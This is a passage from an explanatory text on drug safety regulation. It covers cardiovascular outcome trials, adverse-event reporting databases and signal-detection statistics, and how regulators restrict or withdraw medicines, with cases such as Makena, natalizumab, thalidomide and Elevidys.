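| Liraglutide, LEADER (2016) | 9,340 | 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97) | 22% fewer cardiovascular deaths |
| Canagliflozin, CANVAS (2017) | 10,142 | 0.86 (0.75 to 0.97) | About twice as many amputations |

None of these drugs raised the risk the FDA had asked about, and three of them lowered it. Doctors now prescribe empagliflozin and liraglutide partly to protect the heart. Without the requirement, companies might not have measured this benefit for years. The trials also revealed harms outside their main purpose, such as heart failure on saxagliptin. Critics argued that the money could have gone to research on other treatments, since the trials had not found another drug with the danger suspected in rosiglitazone.

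In 2020 the FDA withdrew its 2008 guidance and proposed requesting a broader safety record instead. Companies would need at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with a new drug before approval, including at least 600 patients with cardiovascular disease. If 1% of patients had an event each year, a trial with 4,000 patient-years on the drug and as many on placebo would produce about 80 events. That is too few to reliably rule out even a 1.8-fold increase in risk, the looser of the two limits in the 2008 guidance.

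## How harms are detected once a drug is on sale

Because trials before approval miss many harms, regulators must keep looking for them in people who use the drug. Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines, especially after approval. Much of it depends on spontaneous reports from doctors, patients and companies who suspect that a drug has hurt someone. Regulators and researchers also use active surveillance, which means searching health records or running studies without waiting for a doctor to suspect a problem. Spontaneous reports are best at revealing rare and unusual illnesses, while active surveillance is better at finding increases in common ones.

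### From a suspicion to an assessment

If a woman develops jaundice three weeks after starting a new drug, she or her doctor can report it to the regulator or the manufacturer without having to prove that the drug caused it. In *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026), the EMA asks patients to report even when the cause is unclear or the package leaflet already lists the side effect. In the United States, doctors and patients report voluntarily, but a manufacturer that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction must tell the FDA within 15 days.

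For years, American reports went into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), which the agency began replacing in March 2026. European reports go into EudraVigilance, which the EMA runs. National authorities in more than 160 countries also contribute to VigiBase, a global database that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains for the World Health Organization. At the end of 2025, VigiBase held 42.4 million reports and FAERS held 26.3 million, according to *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026). Removing duplicates reduced the FAERS total to 20.3 million reports, more than half of which were also in VigiBase.

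Few reports of suspected side effects lead to action. The EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) counts 1.77 million reports on medicines in use that year, including follow-ups, concerning about 1.13 million patients. The EMA and national regulators screen the database for signals, meaning information that suggests a possible new link between a drug and a harm but still needs testing. EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. An expert committee then assessed 60 confirmed signals, 33 from the EMA and 27 from national regulators. By the end of the year, 26 had led to changes in the information for doctors and patients, 12 needed only routine monitoring and 21 were still under assessment. The remaining signal led to a formal review of a live vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, after older people needed hospital care following vaccination.

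Assessors check whether a harm is new and then read the individual cases. For the woman with jaundice, they would ask whether she had viral hepatitis or was taking another drug that damages the liver. They would also ask whether she recovered after stopping the new drug, and whether the jaundice returned if she took it again. One well-documented case can be more persuasive than dozens of reports that name only a drug and an illness.

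### The proportional reporting ratio

Nobody can find every pattern by reading a million cases a year. Regulators therefore use disproportionality analysis, which shows whether an illness makes up an unusually large share of the reports on a drug. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR. Suppose a database contains these reports:

| | Liver failure | Other illnesses | Total |
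|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver failure accounts for 10% of the reports on the new drug and 1% of the reports on other drugs:

PRR = (20/200) / (1,000/100,000) = 10

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.6 to 15.2, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, tested the method on Britain's Yellow Card reports. They counted a drug and an illness as a signal if there were at least three cases, the PRR was at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce, was at least 4. In the example that statistic is about 150. They found 481 signals from 1996 to 1998 for 15 newly marketed drugs with many reports. Of these, 70% were known reactions, 13% were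 probably effects of the patients' underlying diseases, and the remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation.

That usefully reduces the number of cases to examine, but many of the 80 could still have been false alarms. Panajotovikj and Mestres found 8,485 drugs and 24,537 terms for adverse events across four databases, which makes more than 200 million possible pairs of drug and event. Even if only a small fraction of those pairs have any reports, some will pass a statistical test by chance.

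### Why a ratio of 10 does not mean ten times the risk

To calculate a risk, researchers need to know how many people took the drug. If the 20 reports of liver failure came from 10,000 users, at least one user in 500 had liver failure. If they came from ten million users, the reported rate was one in 500,000. The PRR is 10 in both cases because its calculation uses only reports, not the number of users.

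The ratio can also change when the risk does not. If patients send in another 200 reports that the new drug made them feel sick, liver failure falls from 10% of its reports to 5%, and the PRR falls from 10 to 5. If lawsuits over an old painkiller instead added 1,000 reports of liver failure to the database, liver failure would make up about 2% of the reports on other drugs, and the new drug's PRR would also fall from 10 to about 5. When reports about a well-known harm hide a new one like this, the effect is called masking.

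In *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) advise against using disproportionality ratios to decide which of two drugs is safer, and warn that a low ratio does not show that a drug is safe. They criticise the many published studies that treat a high ratio as proof of harm, and recommend that researchers check each signal by reading the case reports and looking for evidence from other sources.

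### Correcting for small counts

A rarely used drug might have only ten reports, one of which mentions liver failure. Its PRR would also be 10, although a single unlucky patient could explain this. To deal with this problem, Bayesian methods start by assuming that the drug and the illness are probably unrelated, and move away from that assumption as reports accumulate.

They compare the observed number of reports, O, with the number expected if the illness made up the same share of reports for every drug, E. In the table above, liver failure accounts for 1,020 of all 100,200 reports, so 200 reports on the new drug should include about two cases. A common version of the method, which *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors* uses for a class of diabetes drugs, adds half a report to each number:

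adjusted ratio = (O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)

| Reports of liver failure on the drug | Expected | Unadjusted ratio | Adjusted ratio | Lower 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| 20 of 200 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 8.1 | 4.8 |

The extra half-report greatly reduces the ratio based on one case but has little effect on the ratio based on 20. Analysts usually require the lower limit to be above 1 before treating a result as a signal, so the single case would not qualify. Another method, the Multi-item Gamma-Poisson Shrinker, bases the size of each ratio's adjustment on the pattern of reports across the whole database.

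Any such correction delays detection of some real harms, because more patients have to fall ill before the lower limit passes the threshold. Regulators do not wait for a statistical signal when an illness is often caused by drugs and rarely by anything else, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels. European assessors review reports of such illnesses even when there are only one or two.

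### Missing reports and sudden surges

Most adverse drug reactions are never reported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of reports with the number of reactions researchers found by other means. The median rate of under-reporting was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. Twenty reports would represent about 330 cases at the median rate, about 110 at 82% and about 1,000 at 98%. Regulators cannot apply a standard correction, because the reporting rate varies with the drug, the illness and the country.

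Serious drug reactions often go unreported too. Hazell and Shakir found a median under-reporting rate of 85% across studies of specific serious reactions. Over six years, Canadian hospitals treated 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening loss of skin that is usually a reaction to a drug. Only 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

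In *Rethinking ADR reporting in clinical practice*, an episode of the podcast Drug Safety Matters, the Swedish physician Mikael Hoffmann argues that efforts to increase reporting of adverse drug reactions fail because doctors care most about the patient in front of them, who gains nothing from a report to a distant agency. The usual explanation is that doctors lack time. Hoffmann wants better ways to document reactions in patients' electronic records, where they can help the next doctor who prescribes for the same person.

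Reporting can also rise suddenly when a drug is in the news. Suppose the new drug has caused 330 cases of liver failure, and doctors have reported 20 of them. If a newspaper story prompts them to report 80 more of the old cases, the PRR rises from 10 to about 36, although the drug is no more dangerous than before. Publicity about one drug can also increase reports about related drugs. After the cholesterol drug cerivastatin left the market because it caused severe muscle breakdown, reports of the same injury increased for other statins, Cutroneo and colleagues note. They add that recent studies have found that publicity is less of a problem for signal detection than researchers once thought.

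Harms are even harder to detect from reports when the drug causes a common illness. Doctors seldom suspect a drug such as Vioxx when a patient has a heart attack. Even if they report some of the extra heart attacks, the database already contains so many reports of heart attacks that the new ones may barely change the ratio.

### Faster publication and AI tools

In August 2025 the FDA began publishing FAERS data daily instead of quarterly (HealthDay, *FDA Now Providing Daily Updates on Adverse Events*, 2025). On 11 March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace FAERS and several other databases. The FDA had been processing about six million reports a year in seven systems, covering products from vaccines to animal food. The FDA's new public dashboard also displays reports from VAERS, the American database for vaccines.

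Outside researchers can now see reports sooner, but AEMS has the same gaps as the databases it replaces. Users must acknowledge a warning that the data cannot be used to establish how often an event occurs or to compare rates between products, according to the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*. The public also cannot read the full case descriptions, which contain private medical information and are often what assessors need most. The FDA still publishes a quarterly list of potential signals under evaluation. According to the agency's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, a drug's appearance on the list does not mean the FDA has found that the drug caused the harm.

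AI already does some of the clerical work. According to the FDA, AEMS includes AI tools that remove private information from reports and digitize documents. Researchers are also using prediction models to find duplicate reports, which can make one patient look like several. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, published in October 2026, describes one such model and its use on a version of VigiBase with about 36 million reports.

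There is less evidence that AI can judge whether a drug caused a particular illness. In 2022 Robert Ball and Gerald Dal Pan, two FDA drug-safety officials, concluded that AI was useful for parts of case processing and evaluation but that people still had to check its work. AI has improved greatly since then, so that conclusion may be out of date. But even if AI could review cases perfectly, it could not assess a reaction that nobody reported. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists*, a 2026 review, points out that many signals still begin when a clinician decides that an event is worth reporting.

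### Searching health records

In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system for detecting drug harms that did not depend on anyone reporting them. The system, Sentinel, uses insurance claims and medical records, and the law required it to cover 100 million people by 2012. Each insurer or health system keeps its own records and arranges them in a common format. When the FDA has a question, it sends them all the same computer program. They run it on their own data and return totals, so the agency does not have to collect everyone's medical history in one place.

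Unlike spontaneous reports, these records show how many people started a drug. Researchers can therefore calculate the share who were later hospitalized with a heart attack, for example, and compare it with the share among people who started a different drug for the same condition.

The blood thinner dabigatran shows how a quick comparison can mislead. After dabigatran was approved in 2010 as an alternative to warfarin, the FDA received an unusually large number of reports of serious bleeding. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding, so they had much less reason to report it in patients taking that drug. An early version of Sentinel found 1.6 cases of bleeding in the stomach or bowel per 100,000 days of treatment with dabigatran, against 3.5 with warfarin. For bleeding inside the skull, the rates were 0.8 and 2.4.

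That first analysis did not adjust fully for differences between the patients. Warfarin users might have bled more because they were older or sicker. A larger database reduces the effect of chance but does not remove this kind of bias. The FDA's David Graham and his colleagues later compared about 134,000 Medicare patients after matching them on many characteristics. Patients on dabigatran had 66% less bleeding inside the skull than those on warfarin, but 28% more major bleeding in the stomach and bowel. Sentinel's early result was therefore right about bleeding in the skull but probably wrong about the gut, at least in older patients.

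Researchers can avoid some of these differences by comparing people with themselves. In a self-controlled case series, they study only people who had the illness, and ask whether it occurred unusually often soon after the drug or vaccine. Suppose 100 people each had one seizure during a year in which they also received a vaccine. If the vaccine has no effect, about four of the seizures should fall within the 14 days after vaccination. If 12 do, the rate in that period is

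(12/14) / (88/351) ≈ 3.4

times the rate during the rest of the year. A person's sex, genes and long-term illnesses cannot explain the difference, because they are the same in both periods. The method works well for sudden illnesses after a brief exposure. It is much less suitable for cancers that develop over decades, or for an illness that makes doctors stop prescribing the drug.

Insurance records also leave out whether the patient took the drug that the pharmacy dispensed, and they seldom record smoking or aspirin bought without a prescription. For some questions researchers therefore set up a registry, a list of people with a particular disease or treatment whom they follow over time. A North American registry of pregnant women taking epilepsy drugs reported in 2012 that 30 of 323 babies exposed to valproate early in pregnancy, or 9.3%, had major malformations, compared with 1.1% of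 babies whose mothers took no epilepsy drug. Researchers could calculate these percentages because the registry had enrolled women during pregnancy and counted the healthy babies too. But women choose whether to join, and it can take years to enrol enough of them.

### Studies that companies must carry out

Under the 2007 law, the FDA can also require a company to run a Phase IV study of a serious risk after a drug is approved, if spontaneous reports and Sentinel will not be enough to assess the risk. The agency can require a new clinical trial only if a less demanding study would not suffice. Companies also agree to some studies voluntarily when the FDA approves a drug.

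Many post-marketing studies finish late or never begin. In 2017, Steven Woloshin and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 614 studies that companies had been required or had agreed to carry out in 2009 and 2010. Five or six years later, companies had completed 54% of them, some after their deadlines, and had not started 20%. An unfinished study is not always overdue, because research on long-term harm can reasonably take a decade. But until the study is finished, doctors prescribe the drug without its results and the company earns money from sales.

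### Six reports among 6.8 million doses

Surveillance worked much faster in spring 2021, when it revealed a rare clotting disorder after Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. The FDA had authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 27 February. On 13 April the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing its use after reviewing six reports to VAERS, from more than 6.8 million doses given. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48 who became ill 6 to 13 days after vaccination, and one of them died.

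The main trial had given the vaccine to about 22,000 people. One of them, a 25-year-old man, had developed the same kind of clot, and the company had paused the trial in October 2020 to investigate. The trial resumed after the investigation found no clear evidence that the vaccine was responsible. By August 2021 the CDC had counted just under four cases per million doses. At that rate, a trial of this size had only about an 8% chance of including any cases, and a single case could not establish that the vaccine was the cause.

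The six women had clots in the veins that drain blood from the brain. Such clots are rare, normally estimated at about 2 to 16 cases per million people a year. At those rates, 6.8 million people would have between 0.6 and 4 cases in two weeks without any vaccine. Six reports of brain clots alone might therefore have been only slightly more than expected.

The cases stood out because the women also had low platelet counts, whereas patients with clots usually have enough platelets. In a study of 865 people who had this type of brain clot before the pandemic, only 8.4% had low platelets, mostly just below normal. On that basis, the CDC should have expected no more than about 0.3 cases with both problems, and the probability of six or more occurring by chance was less than 1 in 100,000. A few weeks earlier, European doctors had described the same combination after AstraZeneca's vaccine and had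 found unusual platelet-activating antibodies in the patients' blood.

The authorities also knew how many people were at risk. Clinics and pharmacies reported the doses they gave, so the CDC could compare cases with doses almost immediately. Each person had received one dose on a known date, and the illness followed within two weeks. The number of people exposed and the time of exposure are less clear with a daily tablet that patients start, stop and sometimes forget.

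Vaccination providers had a legal duty to report serious adverse events, and doctors knew what to look for because of the news from Europe. An active system would probably have taken longer. The CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink, which monitors the records of about 12 million people, covers less than 4% of Americans. If its members had received the new vaccine at the national rate, the chance of finding even one of the six cases among them would have been only about one in five.

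The pause let the CDC warn doctors not to give these patients heparin, the usual drug for clots, because it might make their condition worse. The pause also brought in more reports. By the time it ended on 23 April, the CDC had confirmed 15 cases among nearly 8 million doses, all in women. Because the CDC knew the age and sex of the people vaccinated, it could calculate a rate of about 7 cases per million doses for women aged 18 to 49, and 0.9 per million for older women.

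## How drugs are restricted, suspended and withdrawn

The ten-day pause of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine in 2021 was only a recommendation, but clinics followed it. In May 2022 the FDA limited the vaccine to adults who could not take another one or would otherwise go unvaccinated, and in June 2023 it ended the authorisation at the company's request.

Regulators normally look for the mildest measure that keeps a drug's benefits greater than its risks.

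| Measure | What changes | Who can still get the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Label change | New warnings, doses or reasons not to prescribe | Anyone whose doctor prescribes it |
| Boxed warning | A prominent box on the label describes the gravest risk | Anyone whose doctor prescribes it |
| Required study | The company must measure a suspected risk | Anyone whose doctor prescribes it |
| Restricted distribution | Doctors, pharmacies or patients must register or meet conditions | Patients who meet the conditions |
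| Suspension | Sales stop while regulators review the evidence | Usually only people in trials |
| Withdrawal | The approval ends | Usually only people in trials |

A new warning works only if doctors change what they prescribe, and often they don't. In 1998 the FDA strengthened the boxed warning on cisapride, a heartburn drug that could fatally disturb the heartbeat in people with certain illnesses or on certain other medicines. Walter Smalley and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2000 that, at three American sites, 26%, 30% and 60% of patients taking cisapride in the year before the warning should not have been on it. In the year after, the figures were 24%, 28% and 58%. The manufacturer stopped selling the drug in the United States in 2000.

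### What the 2007 law added

Until 2007 the FDA could not order a company to add a new warning to a drug's label. It had to negotiate the wording, and if the company refused, the agency could only threaten to revoke the drug's approval on the ground that the label was misleading, according to the National Academies' *Ethical and Scientific Issues in Studying the Safety of Approved Drugs* (2012). Companies knew that the FDA would rarely withdraw a useful drug over the wording of its label. The agency and Merck spent more than a year discussing how Vioxx's label should describe its heart risk.

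The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) gave the FDA powers stronger than a request but short of a ban. The FDA can now tell a company that new safety information belongs on a drug's label. The company has 30 days to propose wording or explain why it disagrees. After a discussion period, normally no longer than 30 days, the FDA has 15 days to order the change. These disputes once had no deadline and should now take about two and a half months. A company that disobeys faces fines of up to $10 million.

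This power and the power to require studies after approval apply to every prescription drug, as Pharmaceutical Technology's *FDA Amendments Act Raises Confidence and Questions* explains. For drugs with more serious risks, the FDA can also require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety programme that the company must run to sell the drug. A REMS may require only a leaflet for patients. The strictest ones allow only trained doctors to prescribe the drug, or require patients to register and have a laboratory test before receiving it.

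According to Ropes & Gray (2007), the FDA can impose a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) only if the drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks, and it must consider how many people will use the drug and how serious their disease is. It can impose one years after approval if new safety information emerges. The FDA used this power to restrict rosiglitazone in 2010.

### Why companies usually withdraw drugs themselves

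The FDA must notify a company and offer it a hearing before withdrawing an approval against the company's wishes, under the federal rule *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* (eCFR). The company can contest the evidence and then go to court. The drug normally stays on sale in the meantime.

If a drug is an "imminent hazard" to public health, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend its approval first and offer an expedited hearing afterwards. The secretary cannot delegate this decision, even to the FDA. Joseph Califano used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid, but it has otherwise almost never been used.

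The FDA can order recalls of some prescription drugs, such as opioids, but for most it can only ask the company to recall the drug. The company usually agrees, because if it refused, it would have to defend the drug in public while patients' lawyers collected evidence that it had ignored a warning. Doctors would probably also stop prescribing the drug. Merck, for example, withdrew Vioxx without an FDA order.

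Companies also tend to give up an accelerated approval voluntarily when the drug fails its confirmatory trial. AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* lists several that did so, including Bayer, which in March 2024 withdrew the lymphoma drug Aliqopa and waived its right to a hearing. The company usually agrees because it expects to lose the approval anyway. Voluntary withdrawal is faster than a hearing, but it depends on the company having more to lose by contesting the withdrawal than by agreeing to it.

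### The European procedures

The European Medicines Agency's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) has reviewed the safety of medicines in the European Union since 2012. Each member state appoints a member, and independent scientists, doctors and patients' representatives also have seats. The committee recommends what to do but does not make the final decision.

Where the recommendation goes next depends on how the medicine was approved. If the European Commission approved it for the whole Union, the EMA's main medicines committee gives an opinion and the Commission makes a binding decision. If national authorities approved it separately, their representatives vote on the recommendation. A unanimous vote decides the outcome; otherwise, the Commission decides.

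An ordinary safety review can last many months. Under the urgent procedure for nationally approved medicines, PRAC has 60 days to make its recommendation and the national representatives have 30 more to act on it. A country that needs to act sooner can suspend a medicine in its territory immediately, but it must tell the EMA, the Commission and the other member states by the next working day. The Commission can also impose temporary measures on a medicine it has approved.

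European regulators moved much faster than these limits require in 2018, when patients taking Zinbryta, a multiple sclerosis drug, developed severe inflammation of the brain. The EMA began an urgent review at the end of February. On 2 March, while the review was still under way, Biogen, one of the two companies behind Zinbryta, announced that it would withdraw the drug. On 7 March the EMA recommended immediate suspension and a recall. There were 12 known cases, three of them fatal.

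A European suspension can end if the company produces evidence that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks in some group of patients. Rosiglitazone's manufacturer never produced such evidence.

### How long withdrawal takes

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, identified medicines that companies or regulators withdrew for safety reasons, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. For each one, they looked for the first published report of the harm that led to its withdrawal. The table gives medians in years, with the range of the middle half of the medicines in brackets.

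| Interval | All 462 medicines | Those launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of the harm | 8 (2–20) | 4 (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 (1–15) | 3 (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 (6–34) | 10 (3–19) |

Doctors have become quicker to report harms, but the time between a report and a withdrawal did not consistently shorten among medicines launched after 1960. The figures for recent medicines may look better than they should, because the review could include a drug launched in 2005 only if it was withdrawn within about nine years. Any slower withdrawals are missing.

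Some of this delay was unavoidable, because the first report of a harm is often one doctor's suspicion, and many such suspicions turn out to be wrong. In 71% of withdrawals, the best evidence available beforehand was still case reports. Randomised trials or systematic reviews supported only 7% of the decisions. If regulators had always waited for trials or reviews, many dangerous drugs would have stayed on sale, but by acting on case reports they may also have removed some useful ones.

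Only 43 of the 462 medicines (9.3%) were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 (39%) were withdrawn in just one country. Onakpoya and colleagues rightly call for closer coordination between regulators, but these percentages probably exaggerate how much regulators disagree, because the researchers did not know where each medicine had been sold, and a country cannot withdraw a drug it never approved. Withdrawals were least common in Africa, where many countries have weak regulators. Some drugs withdrawn in one country are officially endorsed in others, as the title of *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* indicates.

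### Makena

The FDA approved Makena, a weekly hormone injection, on 3 February 2011 for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. In a trial of 463 women, 36% of those who received the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on placebo. The trial was too small to show whether the babies were healthier, which was the outcome that mattered. The FDA therefore granted accelerated approval and required a larger confirmatory trial.

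The results came in March 2019, eight years after approval. Among 1,708 women, 11.0% on Makena and 11.5% on placebo gave birth before 35 weeks. Serious complications were about equally common in the two groups of babies. In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing.

Covis, which by then owned Makena, argued that the second trial had tested the drug on the wrong women. Most of them lived outside the United States, many in Russia and Ukraine, and their risk of premature birth was much lower than that of the women in the first trial. Covis wanted Makena to stay available to high-risk women while it did more research. Its explanation was plausible, but nobody had shown that the drug worked in high-risk women, and the FDA's staff found no convincing benefit in higher-risk groups within the large second trial.

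The hearing took place in October 2022, two years after the proposal, and the outside advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. The presiding official then wrote a report, and both sides had until 6 March 2023 to respond, according to the FDA. Covis then offered to withdraw Makena voluntarily if it could wind down sales. The agency refused and ended the approvals of Makena and eight generic versions on 6 April 2023. FDA (2023) published the formal notice in May.

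Makena was on sale for twelve years, the first eight spent waiting for the evidence and the last four acting on it. Throughout that time, women received weekly injections whose risks included blood clots and depression. Fortune (2023) reported that Makena was the first drug with accelerated approval that the FDA had formally forced off the market. In 2011 the FDA had revoked Avastin's approval for breast cancer over its maker's objections, but the drug remained on sale for other cancers.

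Makena's withdrawal was slow partly because the problem was a lack of benefit. Asimov Press' *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs* argues that the agency acts quickly on dangerous drugs but slowly on ones that do not work, such as phenylephrine, a decongestant that pharmacies sold for half a century. Giving priority to dangerous drugs makes some sense because they are more urgent, but patients who take an ineffective drug still bear its risks without benefiting from it.

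In December 2022 Congress replaced the formal hearing for withdrawing accelerated approvals with a shorter process, in which the company can meet the commissioner and appeal in writing. The FDA first used it against the blood cancer drug Pepaxto, and took about seven months from proposal to final decision, compared with two and a half years for Makena. But Pepaxto was an easy case, because its manufacturer had already stopped selling it in the United States.

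In June 2024 European authorities suspended all medicines containing Makena's active ingredient, on PRAC's advice. A study had suggested that people whose mothers received the hormone decades earlier might have a higher risk of cancer. PRAC considered the risk possible but unproven, and there was too little evidence of benefit to justify it.

### Natalizumab's return

Suspending a drug because it is dangerous to a few patients also takes it away from the rest, even if it is very useful to them. Natalizumab (Tysabri) is an antibody that treats multiple sclerosis by keeping immune cells from entering the brain and damaging it. The FDA approved it in November 2004. On 28 February 2005 its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended sales after two trial patients developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or severely disables. PML occurs when the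 immune system fails to control a common virus.

Researchers then re-examined more than 3,000 people who had taken natalizumab in trials. They found one more case, which doctors had misdiagnosed as a brain tumour. With the earlier cases, this put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over an average of 18 months' treatment.

Many patients wanted to take that risk. In the main trial, people on natalizumab had 0.23 relapses a year and those on placebo had 0.73. At those rates, 1,000 patients left untreated for the 15 months before the drug's return would have had about 600 extra relapses. The actual number was lower because most could take older, weaker drugs, but it was still large compared with the one expected case of PML.

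The FDA allowed natalizumab back on the market in June 2006 under a programme called TOUCH. Doctors, pharmacies, infusion centres and patients must register. Before each monthly infusion, a nurse asks the patient about new symptoms that might indicate PML, and withholds the drug if there is any doubt. The doctor reports on each patient every six months and has to renew the authorisation. Patients are therefore enrolled and monitored after approval, much as they would be in a clinical trial.

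TOUCH did not eliminate PML. By the end of February 2012 there had been 212 cases among about 99,600 patients worldwide, or 2.1 per 1,000, and roughly a fifth of the 212 had died. The rate of PML was about twice the original estimate, mainly because people were taking the drug for longer. Nobody knows how many cases the checks prevented, because there was no comparable group of patients treated without them.

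Doctors became much better at predicting who was at risk. In a 2012 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Gary Bloomgren and colleagues at Biogen Idec combined case reports with data from trials and patient registries. Patients with no antibodies to the virus had a risk of at most 0.09 per 1,000. Those who had antibodies, had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system, and had been on natalizumab for more than two years had a risk of 11 per 1,000. Doctors could then offer the drug fairly confidently to the first group and look for alternatives for the second. The researchers needed to know how long patients had taken the drug and to have blood samples from before they fell ill, and spontaneous reports alone would not have supplied either.

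### Thalidomide with a pregnancy test

In July 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy. Patients with AIDS were already obtaining it through unofficial buyers' clubs, so refusing approval would not have kept the drug out of the country. Celgene, the manufacturer, had to run a programme that was compulsory for every doctor who prescribed the drug, every pharmacy that dispensed it and every patient who took it.

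A woman who could become pregnant had to use two forms of contraception and have a negative pregnancy test within 24 hours before starting treatment. She then had a test every week for the first month and every two or four weeks after that. Pharmacies could dispense at most 28 days' supply, with no automatic refills, so a patient who missed her test soon ran out of tablets. Men had to use condoms because the drug can pass into semen.

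By the mid-2000s more than 100,000 people had registered with the American thalidomide programme, most of them for cancer treatment, and it had recorded only a handful of pregnancies exposed to the drug. In Brazil, where doctors used thalidomide for leprosy under looser control and patients sometimes shared tablets, affected children were still being born in the 2000s. The American controls probably account for much of the low number of exposed pregnancies, but only about one registered patient in twenty was a woman who could become pregnant.

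Preventing exposed pregnancies was harder with isotretinoin, an acne drug that also causes birth defects, because so many of its users are young women. The United States introduced a compulsory registry called iPLEDGE in 2006. Shin and colleagues reported in 2011 that the rate of exposed pregnancies among Kaiser Permanente patients in California fell only from 3.1 to 2.7 per 1,000 courses of treatment. A registry can ensure that a woman has a pregnancy test every month, but she may still become pregnant between tests.

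These programmes also take up patients' time, reduce their privacy and sometimes keep them from getting treatment. Clozapine, often the most effective drug for schizophrenia that has not responded to other treatments, can destroy white blood cells, so American pharmacies could dispense it only after a blood test result was on file. Some patients missed doses because of paperwork, and some doctors avoided prescribing the drug. In 2025 the FDA concluded that the clozapine programme was no longer necessary and ended it, but the agency still recommends the blood tests.

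### Elevidys and a request the company refused

A dispute in July 2025 over Elevidys, a gene therapy from the American company Sarepta Therapeutics, tested how much the FDA can achieve by asking. Elevidys treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys boys' muscles, by delivering a gene for a shortened muscle protein in a single infusion. The FDA had given it regular approval for patients who can still walk and accelerated approval for those who cannot.

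By June 2025 two boys who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after treatment, and Sarepta had stopped shipping the therapy for such patients. Then a 51-year-old man died in a Phase I trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, which used the same type of virus to deliver its gene.

On 18 July the FDA put Sarepta's trials for the man's disease on hold and asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The hold was binding, but Sarepta was free to refuse the request and did so. According to Sarepta Therapeutics (2025), the request was informal and the company had first heard of it through the media. The company saw no new danger to patients who could walk, and noted that the man had received a different product at a different dose.

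The FDA could have gone further, because it can suspend the licence of a biological product that endangers health, but it did not need to. Three days later Sarepta agreed to pause all shipments, and its chief executive said the pause was necessary for a productive relationship with the agency (Sarepta Therapeutics). A company with several other products awaiting FDA decisions has strong reasons to keep that relationship.

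The pause alarmed families, because boys with Duchenne steadily lose muscle that no treatment restores. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Update on ELEVIDYS Shipments in the U.S* (2025) described the events as unsettling for the community. But the therapy's benefit was uncertain. Its main trial had missed its primary goal, and in the same month as the pause, the EMA's medicines committee recommended against approving it in Europe.

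On 28 July the FDA told Sarepta that it could resume shipments of Elevidys for patients who can walk, after investigating the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil and finding it unrelated to the treatment. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys* described the reversal as puzzling because the agency's explanation did not address the three deaths that had prompted its request to halt shipments. All three patients had been unable to walk, which supports Sarepta's distinction between patients who can walk and those who cannot. But the agency had known this ten days earlier, so either the first request was too broad or the public explanation was incomplete.

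In November 2025 the FDA and Sarepta agreed to add a boxed warning, require weekly liver tests for at least three months, and limit the approved use to patients who can walk. The FDA also required Sarepta to follow about 200 treated patients for at least a year. If none of them suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, by the rule of three.

Patients who cannot walk can now receive Elevidys only in a trial. About 25 of them in the United States are to take it with sirolimus, an immune suppressant, according to Asianet Newsable. Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) expects to complete enrolment by the end of 2026 and to have 12-week results early in 2027. Even if none of the 25 developed liver failure, that result would be compatible with a true rate of one in nine.

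### Why stopping the supply works

Regulators can remove a drug because it is a physical product that patients must keep getting from a factory through licensed wholesalers and pharmacies. If they stop supplying it, a patient on daily tablets runs out within weeks, even if nobody finds and warns that patient. Batch numbers, and in the United States a tracing system that Congress ordered in 2013, help companies locate stock that has already left the factory. Merrell had no such records for its thalidomide tablets in 1962, and the recall took months.

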